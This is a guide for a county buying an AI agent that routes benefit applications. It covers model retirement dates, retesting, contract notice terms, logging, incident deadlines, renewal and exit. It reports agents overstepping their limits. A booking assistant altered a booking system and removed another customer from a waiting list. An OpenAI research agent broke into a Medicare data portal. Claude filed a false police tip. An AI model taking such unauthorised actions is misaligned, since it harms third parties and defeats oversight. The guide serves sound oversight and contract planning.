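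Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, which is 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. A county comparing bids can ask each vendor for its model's date, since a model with three months left will need a retest almost as soon as the agent goes live.

These notices go to the developer's customer, the vendor, and even the vendor may have to look for them. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own service, but tells customers on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves, because Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own schedules.

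Some vendors do pass the warning on. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make told customers of its automation software that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Make suggested Opus 4.6 as the replacement for Opus 4, whereas Anthropic now recommends Opus 4.8. Before testing, a buyer therefore needs to know which successor its vendor has chosen.

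### From a change notice to a decision

A retest starts from the signed record of the version the county approved, which should give the model's full dated name. The county should keep that record and its test results in its own files, because developers retire testing tools as well as models. OpenAI scheduled its Evals testing tool and its store of reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same day. Zava warns that early access to a new model is less useful to a team that must rebuild its tests in the same weeks.

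The county can also check that the vendor is still running the approved model. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by access key and model. If the vendor uses a separate key for the county's agent, the vendor can send that export to the county every month.

Next, the contract has to define a material change, meaning one that requires notice and a new test. A list covers the obvious cases:

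- a different model or version
- new instructions, tools or permissions
- changes to the filters that block hidden instructions
- a different scanning program, or a new subcontractor that handles applications

Any list can miss small changes, so the county could add a trigger based on test results. After every update, the vendor would run the same 500 applications through the agent and count how many go to a different queue. To set the limit, the county first has to run the unchanged agent twice, because language models do not always give the same answer. If three applications go to different queues between those two runs, a limit of three would cause frequent false alarms, while a limit of ten might be reasonable.

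Some settings cannot be kept when an agent moves to a new model. Anthropic's newer models reject changes to "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. A vendor that had set it low to get steadier answers would need another way to do so, and the county would have to test whether the new method worked.

The notice should name the old and new versions, give the reason for the change, and include the vendor's own test results and the developer's original notice. It should also give the date when the county can start using a test copy of the whole agent on the new model. Zava suggests comparing the two versions on acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task.

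The county then repeats its acceptance test with the same pass marks, using the labelled files it set aside and a few hundred recent ones. It should compare the results file by file, because two versions could make the same number of errors but delay different families. For example, the old version might misread eight handwritten files and the new one eight files in Spanish.

The person who signed the first approval then approves the new version, restricts it to the files it handles well, or stops it. If nobody decides by the change date, the new version should count as unapproved under the contract.

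### A new model in month seven

In month seven, the vendor gives seven days' written notice that it will move the agent to a new model, but the county's test takes three weeks. Staff spend the first week labelling recent files and setting up the test copy, and the second running the files and the attacks on it. In the third week, the new version records its choices on live applications while the old one still routes them.

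With seven days' notice, the new model would go live two weeks before the county had a result. It would sort about 4,800 applications in those two weeks. If it sent 3% of them to the wrong queue, 144 households would be affected before anyone had decided whether to use the model.

Sixty days' notice gives the county time to test the agent on a new model only once. Suppose the vendor passes on the developer's notice within a week and needs three weeks to adapt its software. A three-week test would then end on day 49, 11 days before the old model is retired. But if the agent fails, two weeks of repairs and another three-week test would last until day 84, leaving the county without a working model for 24 days. Staff would have to sort about 8,000 applications by hand during that time. At four minutes each, this would take roughly 530 hours and cost about $27,000. With six months' notice, the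 agent could fail the first test and pass the second with three months left.

Three contract terms would give the county more time.

| Term | What the vendor promises | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | To keep the tested model, instructions and settings until the county approves a change | Keeping a model after the developer has retired it |
| Overlap period | To run old and new versions side by side for at least 60 days | A second set of model charges |
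| Right to delay | To postpone a change while the county tests or the vendor repairs a fault | Engineers' time to maintain an old version for one customer |

Suppose the model costs the vendor 10 cents an application. Sending two months of applications through both versions would add $2,000. Maintaining the old version during a two-month delay would add another $2,000 if it took an engineer ten hours a month at $100 an hour. The county could reasonably offer to pay the $4,000 total, which is under 7% of a $60,000 annual fee.

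A small vendor cannot promise to keep a hosted model running past the developer's retirement date. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running, but customers have to ask its sales team. In practice, the county can protect itself with the right to suspend the agent and its fees after that date, and to end the contract if no successor passes. An open-weight model on the county's own servers avoids this deadline.

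The right to delay also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, because waiting three weeks to fix a known vulnerability could do more harm than an untested update. The vendor could install the fix at once and tell the county the same day. The supervisor could then have staff check every choice the agent makes, or switch the agent off, until the test is finished.

### What to log, and who acts when something goes wrong

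An agent can do damage while appearing to succeed. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that a customer used to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. A report that counted only completed bookings would have shown a success.

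The county's log therefore has to include every action the agent took or attempted, the tool it used, what changed as a result, and anything a safeguard blocked. It should also record each change to the instructions and each stop and restart. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes the information that belongs in an incident report from the records that developers and deployers should keep for investigators. The county can likewise ask for a short notice first and the full record on request, so that the vendor can't justify delaying the notice until it fully understands the incident.

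| Deadline | Action | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Stop the agent and give new applications to staff | The supervisor or deputy, without asking the vendor |
| 24 hours | Tell the other side what happened and stop deleting logs | Whichever side finds the fault |
| 72 hours | List every application that may be affected | The vendor, from the logs |
| 10 working days | Re-sort those applications and write to the applicants | County staff, at the vendor's expense if it caused the fault |
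| 30 days | Explain the cause and show that the repair passed a retest | The vendor |

Within the county, the first notice should go to the supervisor, the IT security team and the lawyers, who can decide whether to tell the county's insurer and the state agency that oversees benefits. The vendor may also suspend the agent if it finds a serious fault. Only the person who signed the approval should be able to restart the agent, because a supervisor with a growing backlog will be tempted to do so too early.

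### Two agencies that were not customers

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours.

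OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information. The company later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and method of the first disclosure inadequate.

The second case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. They then found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after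 the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this group of cases as minimal.

Neither agency was a customer of the system that reached it. Both developers were running their own models for their own purposes, so a customer's notice clause would not have protected the agencies. Even if Services Australia had bought ChatGPT for its staff, a clause about incidents "affecting the service" would probably not have covered the developer's internal research agent.

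By contrast, OpenAI notified the users of its own products who were affected by an incident at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier that held some of their data.

The county could ask for a broader clause requiring the vendor to report any unauthorised contact between its AI systems and the county's, whatever the purpose. This would bind only the vendor, so the model's developer would have to make the same promise, and other developers would still have no duty to report. Protecting organisations that have no contract with a developer would take a law. Australia's government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no reporting rule or start date.

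The Medicare dates also show a weakness in ordinary notice clauses, which usually count the deadline from when the vendor discovers an incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to report it. A 24-hour deadline would have removed most of the 29-day delay but would not have made OpenAI discover the breach sooner. The county's contract should therefore require the vendor to look for incidents, using automatic alerts for forbidden actions and a weekly review of a sample of logs. It should also require the vendor to keep logs for at least a year, because a review on day 54 would miss the incident if the vendor had deleted the logs after 30 days.

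The county can also protect itself as a possible victim by publishing a security contact and having someone check it every few hours, including at weekends.

These cases give little indication of how often purchased agents misbehave. The law firm Lowenstein examined three other disclosures from the summer of 2026 and found that none of the incidents arose in ordinary commercial deployment. The gym booking incident did arise in ordinary commercial deployment, during a task set by the agent's own user.

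### Renewal

The county should start its review at least six months before the contract ends, and earlier if the contract renews automatically. That leaves time for a full test and, if necessary, a new competition. The vendor should state which model it expects to use for the next term and when that model might be retired.

Extra work for the county is a reason to renegotiate the price. Sorting 10,000 applications by hand at four minutes each takes about 667 hours a month. If staff spend 300 hours a month checking the agent's work, the agent saves 367 hours, worth about $18,300 at $50 an hour, compared with a monthly fee of $5,000. If a new model sorts so many applications oddly that checking takes 600 hours, the saving falls to about $3,300, which is less than the fee, so the county would lose money even if the agent met every pass mark.

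If the agent's errors are concentrated in one kind of file, the county has a reason to narrow the contract's scope. For example, if the agent has failed two tests on handwritten forms, the county can renew the contract for typed forms only and pay less. A clean record may justify a wider scope, but only after tests on the new work, because a year of sorting applications doesn't show whether the agent can handle appeals.

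The county should stop using a vendor, whatever discount it offers, if the vendor changed the model without notice, hid an incident or altered a test report, because the county relies on the vendor's word for everything it cannot check. The county should also leave if the same serious fault returns after two repairs, or if no successor model passes testing before the vendor retires the old one. A single incident that the vendor reported promptly and repaired is a much weaker reason to leave, since punishing it would discourage vendors from reporting incidents.

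### Leaving without losing the records

An applicant may appeal against a delay months after the agent has gone, and the county will need to show what happened to the file. It should leave in this order:

1. **Move the work.** Staff or a replacement system take over the routing while the old agent is still available for questions about earlier choices.
2. **Export the records.** These include the logs, caseworkers' changes, test files and results, incident reports, and every version of the instructions and settings. They should be in a format the county can open without the vendor's software.
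3. **Check the export.** Someone picks 100 old applications and tries to reconstruct each decision from the exported records alone. If the model version is missing from 12 of them, the vendor can still supply it.
4. **Cut off access.** The county cancels the agent's accounts and keys, including any that let it read case files or send letters.
5. **Order the deletion.** The vendor deletes the county's data and confirms this in writing. Zava advises agreeing on the form of that record before signing the contract, and checking that it covers fine-tuned models, search indexes, caches and backups as well as uploaded files.

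The contract should require the vendor to keep its service running at the existing price until the county has finished the third step. It should also forbid the vendor from withholding records during a fee dispute. Before anyone orders the deletion, the county's lawyers need to confirm how long state law requires the county to keep the records, and whether any pending appeal or lawsuit requires the vendor to preserve its own copy.
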